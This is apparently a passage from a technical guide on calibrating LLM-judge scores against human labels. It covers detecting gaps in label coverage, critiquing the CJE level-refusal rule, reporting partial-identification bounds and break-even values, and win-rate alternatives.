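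A **Gaussian process** starts from a probability distribution over smooth curves and updates it with the labels. The analyst chooses an average curve to start from and a length scale, which sets how far each label's influence reaches. Well beyond the labels, the estimate returns to the starting curve. If that curve is a constant 0.63 and the length scale is short, the estimate rises back toward 0.63 as scores fall below 0.40, and B's worst-scoring responses end up with an average rating. If the starting curve is A's fitted line, the estimate at 0.15 is 0.25.

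A Gaussian process is attractive mainly because its error bars widen away from the labels, whereas a clamped map's do not. But the analyst's starting assumptions also set how wide the error bars become. A team usually tunes those assumptions on the labels it has, and A's labels contain no information about how sharply ratings might drop below 0.40.

### Two-stage calibration

The methods so far use only the judge score. Judges often favour long responses regardless of quality, so Landesberg and Narayan recommend a version that also uses response length. The first stage fits splines, with a penalty on large coefficients, to predict each response's label from its score and length. This prediction is called the index. The second stage replaces each index value with its rank among the labelled responses and fits isotonic regression to the ranks. The final prediction can't fall as the index rises,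 but it can fall as the raw score rises, because the first-stage splines don't have to be increasing.

In the Arena experiment, this version put 94.4% of pairs of systems in the right order, compared with 91.8% for isotonic regression on the score alone. The typical error in the estimated means was slightly larger, at 0.026 compared with 0.022. The extra stage improved the rankings but not the estimated means, at least on those data.

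With two-stage calibration, what matters is whether labels cover the index. Suppose that the first stage gives

index = 0.20 + 0.8 × score − 0.2 × length in thousands of words

and that A's lowest-scoring labelled responses, at 0.40, were about 300 words long, while its 900-word responses all scored at least 0.70. The lowest labelled index is then 0.20 + 0.32 − 0.06 = 0.46. Now take a 900-word response from B that scores 0.45. The labels cover that score and that length, but they don't cover the combination, and its index of 0.38 lies below every labelled one. The reverse can also happen. A 50-word response that scores 0.35 is outside the labelled range of scores, but its index of 0.47 is inside the labelled range of the index.

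The ranking step also changes how the method fills gaps. Every index below the lowest labelled one gets the same rank, so the second stage clamps them all to the same value. Responses in an interior gap all have the same number of labelled responses beneath them and therefore share a rank. So the map is flat across the gap, even in software that would otherwise draw a sloping line.

Clamping protects the estimate when the first-stage spline falls to −0.18, but not when the spline bends upwards. The second stage gives the same result however far below the labelled range an index lies, so a steep fall does no extra harm. But suppose an unrestricted cubic spline assigns an index of 0.68 to B's responses with a score of 0.15. That index is in the middle of the labelled range, so a check for index values outside the range would not detect the error, and the second stage would rate some of B's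 worst-scoring responses above A's average.

Landesberg and Narayan check for out-of-range responses using the raw score, but the map they recommend uses the index. Their check would therefore miss the 900-word response, which has no labelled response near it, and flag the 50-word one, even though the labels cover its index.

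## Finding the gaps with histograms and counts

Of B's 1,000 responses, 150 scored below 0.40, so the choice between the methods in the last section matters. If only two had scored that low, every method would give B almost the same mean. A team can find out whether the choice matters before paying any raters, using only the judge scores and a list of which responses have labels.

### From histograms to a table

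1. Divide the score scale into bins, and use the same bins for every set of scores.
2. Plot the labelled scores and each system's full set of scores as percentages. With raw counts, B's 1,000 responses would dwarf the 200 labels.
3. Put both counts for each bin in a table.
4. Mark the bins where the system has many responses and the labels are few or absent.
5. Compute the out-of-range share and a few other summary numbers for each system.

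All the scores must come from one judge with one set of grading instructions, as the *CJE* documentation requires. If the team had updated the judge after scoring A, a 0.7 for A and a 0.7 for B might mean different things and wouldn't belong in the same bin.

It also helps to plot all of A's scores, not only the labelled ones. If the labelled responses were chosen at random, their scores should have roughly the same histogram as the full set. If 10% of A's responses scored above 0.9 but none of the 200 labelled ones did, the probability of that happening by chance would be below one in a billion. More likely, somebody filtered the labels or loaded one file on a scale of 0 to 100 and the other on a scale of 0 to 1.

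One way to set the minimum number of labels per bin in step 4 is to estimate how much random error each bin adds to the system's mean. If individual labels vary around the map with a standard deviation of 0.2, as assumed earlier, a bin with k labels and a share r of the system's responses adds a standard error of about r × 0.2/√k.

| Judge score | Labels | B's responses | B's share | Standard error added to B's mean |
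|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.3 | 0 | 150 | 15.0% | undefined |
| 0.4–0.5 | 40 | 75 | 7.5% | 0.002 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 50 | 125 | 12.5% | 0.004 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 50 | 215 | 21.5% | 0.006 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 40 | 280 | 28.0% | 0.009 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 20 | 155 | 15.5% | 0.007 |

The bin from 0.8 to 0.9 has the fewest labels of the five labelled bins, but the bin from 0.7 to 0.8 adds more error because it contains more of B's responses. These figures slightly overstate the error, since a fitted curve also uses labels from neighbouring bins, but they are good enough for deciding which bins to worry about. Together the five bins contribute a standard error of about 0.013 to B's mean. By comparison, the methods in the last section gave estimates of B's mean from 0.614 to about 0.67, and they differed only in the top row of this table.

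The table leaves out the bins from 0.3 to 0.4 and from 0.9 to 1.0, which contain neither labels nor any of B's responses. They are not gaps for B, but the top bin would be a gap for a third system with responses that scored above 0.9. Coverage depends on the system as well as the labels, so the team has to repeat the count for every system it evaluates.

The counts cannot show whether B's responses at 0.75 deserve the same ratings that A's received at that score. Testing whether the ratings transfer from A to B requires labels on B's own responses.

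### How wide to make the bins

Wide bins can hide a gap. Suppose the team used two bins, split at 0.5. The lower one would contain 40 labels and 225 of B's responses, or fewer than six responses per label, which looks like adequate coverage. But all 40 labels are above 0.40, and 150 of the 225 responses are below 0.30. Putting a bin edge at each end of the labelled range prevents this.

Bins that are too narrow can show gaps that are only due to chance. If the team cut the labelled range into 50 bins of 0.01, about two would be empty by chance, most likely above 0.8, where A has the fewest labels. Bins of 0.1 are a reasonable start for 200 labels, while bins of 0.2 might be better for 50. If a gap disappears when the bins get slightly wider or the edges move, the model can probably interpolate across it without much harm, unless the gap is at an end of the scale.

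Gaps can also be found without bins, by measuring the distance from each response's score to the nearest labelled score. For B, 150 responses are more than 0.05 from any label, and this count doesn't depend on where the bin edges fall. A limitation is that one nearby label counts as much as forty.

### Judges that use a few round numbers

All of this assumes that scores are spread along a scale, but many judges don't produce such scores. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, reanalysed the public sample data that come with CJE, which have the same judge and source of labels as the Arena experiment. Of the 480 labelled responses from the base system, 61.0% had a judge score of exactly 0.85, and 86.3% scored 0.85 or higher. So about 293 labels were at one score, and only about 66 were at all the scores below it.

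A spike like this causes trouble when it falls on a bin edge, as 0.85 does if the bins are 0.05 wide. Some programs count a score on the edge in the bin above, others count it in the bin below, and rounding errors can also move it. A team that tabulated its labels with one program and its system's scores with another could find hundreds of responses in a bin with almost no labels, even though both sets have scores of 0.85. Bins with equal numbers of labels don't work either, because six of the nine cut points needed to divide Sood's 480 scores into tenths would be 0.85.

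The simplest solution is to give each distinct score its own row in the table. The table is also easier to read than the plot here, because the small bars are the ones that matter, and a 1% bar is almost invisible next to a 61% bar.

The sample data also show why the total number of labels is a poor guide. When Sood compared systems on the same prompts, the judge scored the deliberately unhelpful system 0.54 lower on average than the base system over 20 prompts. The base system's mean score over the 480 labelled responses was 0.84, so most of the unhelpful system's responses probably have scores at which the base system has few labels, and the 293 labels at 0.85 are of little use for them. A copy of the base system, run with a different random seed, got the same score as the original on 12 of 14 prompts, so the existing labels are at the scores where that system needs them.

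### Pass/fail judges

A pass/fail judge has only two possible scores, so the table has two rows. Both rows need human labels if the judge gives the system both verdicts. If the judge fails 2% of responses, a random sample of 50 labeled responses has about a 36% chance of including no failed ones (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

The error can be large when the labels come from another system. In the earlier pass/fail example, the judge failed 400 of 1,000 responses, and their expected label was 0.125. If the only labels came from a system that the judge had always passed, clamping would give those 400 responses 0.75, the value for a pass. The estimated mean would be 0.75 instead of 0.50.

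Software should report a row with no human labels as missing. *Trusting your judges*, a guide to an evaluation tool for the website software Drupal, gives an example. If the human-labelled set contains only passes or only fails, the tool stores the judge's rate for the absent class as unknown rather than zero.

That safeguard concerns a slightly different gap. Error rates, such as "the judge passes 30% of incorrect responses", group responses by their human label, so they need some responses that people passed and some that people failed. The calibration map groups responses by the judge's verdict, so it needs human labels on some responses that the judge passed and some that it failed. A labelled set can meet only one of these requirements. If people passed 30 of 50 responses and failed 20, but the judge passed all 50, both error rates would be defined, but the map would have no value for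 a fail from the judge.

### Two-stage calibration

Landesberg and Narayan's procedure can choose automatically between one-stage and two-stage calibration, and they recommend saving the choice with the results. The team should therefore first check which kind of map it has. If the map has two stages, the team should make the same histograms and table with the first-stage index in place of the judge score.

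The index has to be the first stage's raw output, before conversion to ranks. Ranking spreads the labelled responses evenly, with 20 of A's 200 labels in each tenth of the scale, so every bin has labels. A gap in the labels then appears only as many of the system's responses sharing a single rank, which is easy to mistake for a common score.

The raw scores are still worth plotting separately, because only that plot would show the team which low-scoring responses an upward-bending spline had moved into the middle of the index.

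If the model includes response length, a table of label counts by score and length is also useful. Five score bins and three length bands make 15 cells, so 200 labels average about 13 per cell, and some cells will have none. With many more variables, most cells would be empty, and the team would have to rely on the first-stage model to fill them.

### The out-of-range share and the affinity

Summary numbers are easier to compare across twenty systems than twenty tables are. Landesberg and Narayan define three that are relevant to label coverage.

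The out-of-range share, 15% for B, is the fraction of a system's responses that score below the lowest labelled score or above the highest.

The boundary slopes are the slopes of the fitted map within the lowest and highest tenths of the labelled scores. For A, both are about 0.8 because the fitted line is nearly straight.

The Bhattacharyya affinity measures how much two histograms overlap. If p_b is the share of the first set of scores in bin b, and r_b is the share of the second set, then

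affinity = Σ √(p_b · r_b)

where the sum runs over all the bins. Two identical histograms have an affinity of 1, and two histograms with no bin in common have an affinity of 0. For A's labelled scores and B's full scores, the five bins they share give

0.122 + 0.177 + 0.232 + 0.237 + 0.124 ≈ 0.89

Landesberg and Narayan set a minimum affinity of 0.85, so B passes even though 15% of its responses have no label anywhere near them.

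The reason is the square root. Let q be the share of the system's responses in bins without labels. Those bins add nothing to the sum. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the remaining bins can add at most √(1 − q), and they reach that maximum when the covered responses are distributed exactly like the labels. So

affinity ≤ √(1 − q)

For B, 15% of the responses have scores with no labels, which limits the affinity to √0.85 ≈ 0.92, only 0.08 below the maximum of 1. The two histograms also have different shapes between 0.40 and 0.90, which lowers the affinity to 0.89. Solving √(1 − q) = 0.85 gives q ≈ 0.28, so a system can pass the 0.85 threshold with about 28% of its responses at unlabelled scores.

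A stricter minimum affinity would not solve the problem. Guaranteeing that no more than 5% of responses are uncovered would require an affinity of at least √0.95 ≈ 0.975, but random noise also lowers affinity. With 50 labels, 1,000 scored responses and ten well-filled bins, two samples from the same distribution have an expected affinity of about 0.976, so a minimum of 0.975 would reject a large share of good cases.

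The affinity can also be low when labels cover the system's whole score range. If a system's scores all lay between 0.8 and 0.9, its affinity with A's labels would be √0.10 ≈ 0.32, and it would fail badly. But the team has 20 labels in that bin, so the only problem is a standard error of about 0.04.

The 0.85 minimum is part of Landesberg and Narayan's test for importance weighting, not a check of label coverage. Importance weighting reweights one system's logged responses to estimate how another system would perform. Similar score distributions matter for this technique because very unequal weights make the estimate unstable. Their main method scores new responses from each system and doesn't need this overlap, and the *CJE* documentation now directs users who want importance weighting to an old version of the software. The affinity is the wrong check for missing labels, though it is easy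 to adopt as a general check because it uses judge scores and has a published threshold.

### How much chance alone leaves out

Some of a system's responses will fall outside the labelled range even if the labels come from that very system. Suppose there are m random labels, and take one more response from the same continuous distribution. It is equally likely to hold any of the m + 1 places in the order of scores. It therefore has a chance of 1/(m + 1) of being the lowest and the same chance of being the highest, so

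expected out-of-range share = 2/(m + 1)

The actual share varies around this figure, and the chance that it exceeds 5% is m × 0.95^(m−1) − (m − 1) × 0.95^m.

| Random labels | Expected out-of-range share | Chance that it exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.2% | 91% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 30 | 6.5% | 55% |
| 50 | 3.9% | 28% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 4% |
| 200 | 1.0% | under 0.1% |

The label counts in the upper rows are realistic. *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, a Chrome for Developers guide from Google, recommends 30 to 50 human-rated pairs for aligning a judge. The *CJE* documentation advises 20 or more random labels for each system and calls 10 labelled prompts the practical minimum. With so few labels, a fixed limit of 5% would often flag even the system the labels came from, so it is better to compare the share of responses out of range with 2/(m + 1). If a judge favours round numbers,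 the expected share is somewhat smaller than the formula gives, because a response that ties with the lowest or highest labelled score is not out of range.

B's 15% is too far above the 1% expected with 200 labels to be due to chance. A scores low much less often than B does. If their scores had the same distribution, the probability that all 200 random labels would miss the lowest-scoring 15% would be 0.85²⁰⁰, or less than one in 100 trillion.

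A single empty bin is much weaker evidence. A bin with 1% of the pool's responses has a probability of 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08 of getting none of 250 labels, and a histogram may have many such bins. With ten of them, the chance that at least one has no label is about 57%. One empty bin between two labelled ones may therefore be due to chance, but three empty bins in a row at the end of the scale clearly need attention if they hold 15% of a system's responses.

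### One stray label, and gaps in the middle

The out-of-range share depends on just two labelled responses, the lowest-scoring and the highest-scoring. If one more of A's responses, with a score of 0.05, had a label, the labelled range would run from 0.05 to 0.90. Assuming B's scores are evenly spread within the lowest bin, only about 25 of its responses would then fall outside the range, and B's out-of-range share would drop from 15% to 2.5%. The affinity would rise to 0.91. B would look fine by both measures, although the team would have added only one human label.

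That one rating would then determine whether A or B has the higher mean. A's mean is 0.63. With straight lines between fitted points, B's mean would be about 0.61 if the rater gave the stray response 0.10, and about 0.64 if the rater gave it 0.40.

A stray label has less effect on a summary based on a percentile, such as the share of a system's scores below the tenth percentile of the labelled scores. That share was 31% for the buggy system in CJE's programming experiment, and would be about 10% for a system whose scores had the same distribution as the labelled ones. The tenth percentile of A's labelled scores is about 0.45, and 19% of B's responses score below that, with or without the stray label. This shows that B relies on the bottom of the map more than A does, but not whether labels there are absent or only sparse.

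Gaps inside the labelled range don't affect the out-of-range share. If 20% of a system's responses fall in a stretch in the middle that has no labels, and the rest are distributed exactly like the labels, its out-of-range share is zero and its affinity is √0.80 ≈ 0.89, the same as B's. Only the bin counts show the gap, so it makes sense to also report the share of a system's responses in bins with no labels.

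| Case | Out-of-range share | Affinity | Share in bins with no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 15% | 0.89 | 15% |
| B, with one stray label at 0.05 | 2.5% | 0.91 | 10% |
| System with 20% of its responses in an interior gap | 0% | 0.89 | 20% |
| System with every score between 0.8 and 0.9 | 0% | 0.32 | 0% |

The last column is the most useful of the three, but a single label removes a bin from it. In the second row, the stray label stops the 50 responses in the lowest bin from counting as uncovered. Counting bins with fewer than, say, five labels as uncovered would put B back at 15%.

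### CJE's rule and its second condition

Under Landesberg and Narayan's rule for refusing level claims, CJE flags a system and withholds its mean label if more than 5% of the system's responses are out of range and the map is also flat at its boundaries.

They justify the 5% with a worst-case argument. If labels run from 0 to 1, an error in the value assigned to 5% of the responses can't move the mean by more than 0.05. This is correct as long as the map is right everywhere else, but they chose their default thresholds for studies that aim to detect differences of about 0.02 between systems, and an undetected error of 0.05 would swamp such a difference. To rule out errors above 0.02 by this argument, a team would need to set the limit at 2%. By the formula above, meeting that limit on average takes at least 100 labels.

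The second condition is harder to defend. A's map has a slope of 0.8 at its lower boundary, which is far from flat, so B would not trigger the rule even though it has three times the permitted share of out-of-range responses. CJE would report B's clamped mean, 0.646, which is above A's only because of the clamping.

The condition seems to point the wrong way. Suppose ratings go on falling below the labelled range at the same rate as just inside it. Clamping then overrates the system by

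out-of-range share × boundary slope × average distance below the range

B's low-scoring responses lie 0.25 below the range on average, so this comes to 0.15 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.03, the error found in the last section. If the trend is flat at the boundary, the formula gives zero. The published rule therefore forbids a level claim when the trend in the labels suggests that clamping is harmless, and allows one when the trend suggests that clamping causes error.

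There is a fair argument for the condition if the method extends the slope past the last label. A flat boundary may mean that the judge's scores no longer track quality at that end of the scale, so a still lower score would add no information. A rising boundary suggests that the scores are still informative, which is some reason to trust the map a little further out. But isotonic regression with clamping discards the slope at the last label, so its estimate can't use any information the lower scores contain.

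The boundary slope of an isotonic fit is also very noisy in practice. Across A's lowest 20 labels, the expected rating rises by only 0.04, while individual labels vary by 0.2. The algorithm will often merge most of those labels into one block, making the fitted slope zero even though the true relation is steep. In the last section's example with eight labels, the fitted map is flat between the two lowest scores, 0.40 and 0.46. If the first label had been 0.20 instead of 0.50, the map would have risen from 0.20 to 0.40 between those scores, a slope of more than 3, so a single harsh rating could turn the warning off.

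Landesberg and Narayan state the rule inconsistently. Their pseudocode refuses a level claim only when both conditions are met. Their summary table of assumptions lists an out-of-range share of at most 5% and non-flat boundaries side by side, as if a system had to satisfy both to pass. B would then fail on its out-of-range share alone. In their discussion of limitations, they write that levels "are not point-identified" once a system's scores leave the labelled range, and they don't mention the slope inside it. This last statement is correct. The slope is a reasonable guide to how large the error might be, but it doesn't justify skipping the warning. A flat boundary isn't safe either, since ratings may drop sharply just beyond it.

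The current software may no longer use the two-part rule. The *CJE* documentation for version 0.11 describes a "REFUSE-LEVEL" badge for a system whose judge scores fall outside the labelled range, but the description mentions no minimum share or slope condition. The software probably allows some tolerance, because if one response outside the range were enough to trigger the badge, almost every system with a modest number of labels would be flagged, for the reasons in the table of chance results.

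The worked example in the documentation doesn't show which version of the rule the badge uses. It has 10 labelled responses with scores from 0.62 to 0.95, and all 20 of the new system's scores lie between 0.70 and 0.95, so no version would flag it. A team that relies on the badge can test it with an invented data set that has a steep map and 15% of one system's scores below the lowest labelled score, like B's. If the badge appears, the team can gradually lower that share until it disappears, then repeat the test with a flat map to see whether the slope matters.

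## What to report while part of the range has no labels

Until someone labels B's 150 low-scoring responses, the team can describe B only with the labels it has. The usual report is a point estimate with a 95% confidence interval. Suppose, as before, that individual labels vary around the map with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that the clamped value at the bottom is based on A's 20 lowest-scoring labels. B's clamped mean is then 0.646, with a standard error of about 0.016 and an interval from 0.61 to 0.68. This interval doesn't account for the possibility that the clamped value is wrong, so it can make the result look more precise than it is.

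### Why the interval doesn't widen

The bootstrap imitates repeating the study. In Landesberg and Narayan's version, the program draws prompts at random with replacement until it has as many as in the original data, refits the map to the labels it drew, and computes the system's mean again. After 2,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The jackknife is cheaper. It splits the labels into K parts and refits the map K times, leaving out one part each time. If V₋ₖ is the estimate without part k, and V̄ is the average of the K estimates, the map's contribution to the standard error is

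SE² = ((K − 1)/K) × Σ (V₋ₖ − V̄)²

Both methods measure how far the estimate moves when the labels change. But below 0.40, each refitted map stays constant at its value at its lowest label. Suppose that value is 0.42, 0.43, 0.45, 0.47 and 0.48 in five jackknife refits. Because low-scoring responses make up 15% of B's total, the formula gives a standard error of 0.007 for their contribution to B's mean. If people would rate those responses at 0.10, clamping overestimates B's mean by 0.05, more than seven times the standard error.

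B's true mean would then be 0.593, and the usual interval would contain it in only about one in ten repetitions of the study. Labelling another 1,800 of A's responses would reduce that to almost none, because the interval would shrink around 0.646.

In the worked example in the *CJE* documentation, the candidate system has no labels but, oddly, has a narrower interval (0.766 to 0.882) than the production system, which has ten labels (0.696 to 0.876). The documentation explains that the candidate's interval includes the error in fitting the map but not the chance that the map is inaccurate for the candidate's responses. A system like B has the same problem and also has a gap in its labels.

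### Bounds, from the fewest assumptions to the most

The team can report every value that its assumptions allow for the 150 responses, instead of choosing one. Each row of this table adds one assumption to those in the rows above it.

| Added assumption | Mean of the 150 responses | B's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings lie between 0 and 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| A's map holds for B at scores from 0.40 to 0.90 | 0 to 1 | 0.578 to 0.728 |
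| Expected ratings never fall as the score rises | 0 to 0.45 | 0.578 to 0.6455 |
| Below 0.40, the map's slope is at most 1.6 | 0.09 to 0.45 | 0.591 to 0.6455 |
| Below 0.40, the map's slope is at most 0.8 | 0.25 to 0.45 | 0.616 to 0.6455 |

The second row uses the worst-case bounds that Charles Manski developed for missing data. Imbens and Manski (2004) set them out for an outcome between 0 and 1 in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*. If a share p of the outcomes is observed and has mean μ, the overall mean is at least pμ (if every missing outcome is 0) and at most pμ + (1 − p) (if every missing outcome is 1). The gap between these bounds is the missing share, 1 − p, regardless of sample size. For B, p is 0.85 and μ is 0.68.

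But B's case is worse than the one in their paper, where p is the share of people whose outcomes somebody recorded. Nobody has rated any of B's responses, so strictly p is zero and the bounds are 0 to 1, as in the first row. The 0.68 comes from A's map and depends on the assumption that the map transfers to B. The range in the second row is therefore worst-case only for the 150 responses. If the map could be wrong by 0.05 in either direction for B's covered responses, each end of that range would move outwards by about 0.04.

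Adding the rule that the map must never decrease caps the mean of the low-scoring responses at 0.45, which removes more than half of the range, all from the top. The new upper end is the clamped estimate, 0.646, so a team that reports this as its best estimate of B's mean is reporting the highest mean the rule allows. If the team doubts the rule, for instance because B's low-scoring responses might be sensible refusals, it should report the second row.

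The last two rows also limit how steeply ratings can fall below 0.40. At a slope of 0.8, the lowest possible mean rating for the 150 responses is 0.25, the same as the straight line gives. At a slope of 1.6, the line would give a mean of 0.05, but part of it would fall below zero. Stopping the line at zero raises the minimum mean to about 0.09.

Pfister and Bühlmann also use their assumption about slopes to estimate upper and lower bounds instead of the function itself. The bounds coincide wherever there are data and differ only where the analyst extrapolates. The analyst can compute them from any fitted curve. For A's nearly straight map, both bounds are close to 0.616. The table's slope limits are looser because they also let the map level off.

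A's labels can't justify a slope limit of 0.8 or 1.6, because the steep map considered earlier fits every label even though its slope just below 0.40 is 3.5. It is best to report a slope limit as a sensitivity check, with at least two values. The team should choose the values before seeing which system each one puts ahead.

Another option is to have other language models rate the 150 responses instead of people. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) considers panels of models that label the same items. The usual way to recover the truth from such a panel assumes that the raters' mistakes are independent given the true label. Models that share training data and tendencies may well make the same mistakes, and without the independence assumption the panel's answers give only a range. The paper's bounds rely on outside validation of how often a model is right.

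For example, suppose labels are pass or fail, and validation shows that a second model passes at least 80% of good responses and fails at least 90% of bad ones. If it passes 20% of the 150, at most 0.20/0.80 = 25% of them are good. It fails the other 80%, so at most 0.80/0.90 = 89% are bad, and at least 11% are good. A range of 11% to 25% would be very useful, but it depends on the validated rates applying to responses like these, and checking that requires human labels on some of them.

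### The break-even value

For a choice between A and B, the most useful number may be the average rating at which the 150 responses would make the two systems equal. With A at 0.63, it is

(0.63 − 0.578) / 0.15 ≈ 0.35

B is better than A only if people would rate B's uncovered responses above 0.35 on average. When the report states this threshold, everyone can argue about the same question, and someone who has read a few dozen of the responses may have an informed opinion.

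It can help to state what B's lead depends on. If each of the 150 responses is either a total failure, rated 0, or about as good as A's weakest, rated 0.45, B is better as long as no more than 34 are total failures. If ratings instead fall in a straight line below 0.40, B is better as long as the slope is less than about 0.41, half the slope in the labelled range.

The *CJE* software also reports a break-even value, but defines it as the net calibration shift, averaged over all responses, that would remove the lead. In the documentation's example, the candidate leads by 0.038 and the break-even shift is −0.0378. B's clamped lead over A is 0.0155, so a shift of −0.0155 would remove it. If the map is right in the labelled range, the whole error has to come from the uncovered 15%. The value there would then have to drop by 0.0155/0.15, or about 0.10, from 0.45 to 0.35. Both figures describe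 the same error, but averaging it over all responses makes it sound less serious.

The software also accepts a margin that users set in advance. Suppose the team would switch only if B was better by at least 0.05, to cover the cost of the change. B's mean would have to reach 0.68, so the 150 responses would have to average (0.68 − 0.578) / 0.15 = 0.68. With a rising map they can't average more than 0.45, so the team can keep A without paying for more labels. A minimum standard can also settle the decision in B's favour without more labels. If the company requires a mean of 0.55, B meets it even if people would rate all 150 responses at zero. If it requires 0.60, the break-even value is 0.15, and B may or may not meet the standard.

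### Adding sampling error to the bounds

So far the bounds treat the 0.68, the 0.45 and the 15% as exact, but all three are estimates. Imbens and Manski give an interval that covers both kinds of uncertainty. If L and U are the estimated lower and upper bounds, it runs

from L − C × SE_L to U + C × SE_U

where C solves

Φ(C + (U − L)/SE_max) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and SE_max is the larger of the two standard errors. When the bounds are far apart compared with the standard errors, the first term is practically 1 and C is 1.645 instead of the usual 1.96. The true mean can be close to only one end of a wide range, so an error in the other end hardly matters. Stoye (2007) explains in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* that a 90% interval for the whole range is a 95% interval for the true value.

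As the range shrinks, C has to rise again. If the bounds were half a standard error apart, C would be about 1.77, and if they coincided it would be 1.96. Imbens and Manski found that always using 1.645 would lower the interval's actual coverage to about 90% for very narrow ranges. It would also wrongly make the interval shorter when a few outcomes were missing than when none were.

Under the assumptions at the start of this section, the standard error is about 0.016 at both ends of B's range with a rising map. One easily forgotten source of error at the lower end is that another 1,000 responses from B might include 130 or 170 low-scoring ones instead of 150. The bounds are more than four standard errors apart, so C is 1.645, and the interval for B's mean runs from about 0.55 to 0.67. With the worst-case bounds, it runs from 0.55 to 0.75.

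The team needs to do the same calculation for the difference between the systems, because A and B share a map and some of the label noise cancels. With a rising map, B minus A lies between −0.052 and 0.0155. If the two systems answered different prompts, the standard errors are about 0.013 at the lower end and 0.011 at the upper end, which gives an interval from −0.07 to 0.03. B could therefore be clearly worse than A. The ordinary interval around the clamped difference runs from −0.01 to 0.04, which would lead a reader to conclude that B is probably a little better and at worst about equal. Both intervals rule out a lead of 0.05, so the decision to keep A in that case still holds.

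Isotonic regression tends to fit too low a value at the lowest label, so the upper bound may also be too low. Using the average of A's 20 lowest-scoring labels, about 0.47, avoids this and raises the top of B's range only from 0.646 to 0.649.

Stoye found that Imbens and Manski's proof implicitly assumes that when the true range has no width, the estimated width is almost exactly zero. This assumption holds for means with missing data, because the estimated width is exactly zero when no outcomes are missing. B's bounds are similar, since their width is proportional to the share of uncovered responses. The assumption can fail if the two bounds come from separate sources. For example, if the team took its ceiling of 0.45 from the map and its floor from an old audit in which low-scoring responses averaged 0.60, the lower bound would be above the upper one. Stoye's alternative interval can be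 empty in such a case, which indicates that the assumptions conflict.

### Refusing a level claim

Landesberg and Narayan withhold a system's mean once the system triggers the rule described in the last section. They grey out the level estimate, display the out-of-range share, report only rankings with cautious intervals for the differences, and recommend labelling at the uncovered scores. They also recommend reporting bounds but give no formula for them.

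The procedure should withhold the clamped estimate of 0.646 and instead report that B's level is between 0.578 and 0.6455. Reporting these bounds matters more than withholding the estimate, because they are still useful. A company whose minimum standard is 0.55 can tell from them that B meets it, though only just once sampling error is included.

Reporting the ranking is harder to defend. B ranks above A only because clamping gives 0.45 to B's low-scoring responses, so a report that omits B's mean but still ranks B first relies on the same unsupported number. A's 0.63 lies inside every range for B's mean in the table of bounds, so the data do not identify the ranking either. Landesberg and Narayan's definition also implies this, since it requires the map to preserve the order of the systems.

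Their evidence that a ranking can hold when the level is refused is the deliberately unhelpful system in the Arena experiment, which the map overrated by 0.31. The level was refused there because a test of transfer failed, not because of a count of out-of-range scores. They write that the system's corrected value, about 0.48, is still far below the others' 0.75 or so. These numbers are inconsistent. If 0.48 were the corrected value, the uncorrected estimate would have been 0.79, and the unhelpful system would have ranked first. More likely, 0.48 was the uncorrected estimate and the true mean was about 0.17. Sood's reanalysis of the sample data supports this reading. Over 20 shared prompts, GPT-5 rated the unhelpful system 0.645 below the base system, whose labelled responses averaged 0.754. On this reading, the ranking held because even the inflated estimate was 0.27 below the rest, a much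 larger gap than the 0.016 between A and B.

A ranking can also hold when two systems have the same gap. Suppose a system C has 15% of its responses below 0.30, spread over the same scores as B's, and its covered responses average 0.64. With a rising map, C's mean lies between 0.544 and 0.6115, which overlaps B's range. But if one map holds for both systems, the low-scoring responses add the same unknown amount to each mean, so that amount cancels in the comparison and B is ahead by 0.85 × (0.68 − 0.64) = 0.034. Because bounds can overlap even when the ranking is known, the team should compute bounds for the difference directly. The unknown amount doesn't cancel in a comparison with A, because A has hardly any responses at those scores.

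The current *CJE* software has stricter rules than the paper for naming a winner. According to its documentation, it never silently names a flagged system as the best. If a system has no labels of its own, the software does not report a decision-ready winner, even when the interval for the difference excludes zero.

The 5% tolerance in the paper's rule is even less suitable for rankings than for levels. In a comparison, the errors of two systems can total as much as 0.10, five times the 0.02 difference the thresholds are meant for. A rising map reduces the combined error, but with A's map it can still reach 0.03, because 5% of responses below the labelled range can raise one mean by up to 0.0225 and 5% above it can lower the other by up to 0.0075. To keep the error under 0.02, the team could tolerate about 4% of responses below the range or 13% above it. Bounds already account for all this,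 so a team that always reports them doesn't need a cut-off.

### Win rates as an alternative

Sood proposes estimating a win rate instead of levels. The win rate is the share of prompts on which people would prefer one system's response, with ties counting as half. The calibration then maps the difference between two judge scores to the chance of winning. Sood found that the judge in the CJE sample was better at comparing responses than at scoring them. On 49 prompts with labelled responses from two systems, it gave both responses the same score on 23 and picked the better response on 22 of the other 26. It did best where the answer was obvious, getting all 18 untied comparisons with the unhelpful system right, but only 4 of 6 with a system that differed from the base system only in its instructions.

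The missing labels affect win rates too. The team has no labelled pairs of A's and B's responses, so it would have to fit the map to pairs of A's responses. Suppose that B scores 0.25 on a prompt and A scores 0.60. The team has labels for pairs of A's responses that are 0.35 apart, such as 0.45 and 0.80, but none for a response that scores 0.25. Using the map here assumes that a difference of 0.35 means the same everywhere on the scale.

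A win rate also measures only how often one system beats another, so it leaves out how badly a usually better system sometimes fails. If B were better than A by 0.05 on 85% of prompts and worse by 0.40 on the rest, its win rate would be 85%, but its mean would be 0.0175 below A's. Sood accepts this limitation and warns against using win rates for absolute safety thresholds.

### Restricting the claim to covered responses

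The team could instead report B's mean only for responses that score between 0.40 and 0.90. If the map transfers, they can legitimately say, "These responses make up 85% of B's output and have an estimated mean of 0.68." But comparing that mean with A's 0.63 would be misleading, because the restriction removes B's worst responses and none of A's. Dropping A's lowest-scoring 15% as well would raise A's mean to about 0.66 and reduce B's apparent lead from 0.05 to about 0.02.

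Dropping the same prompts for both systems is fairer, but B's failures still determine which prompts are dropped. The team can avoid this problem by choosing a restriction without looking at B's scores, such as "questions about billing", as long as B's scores on those questions all fall in the labelled range.

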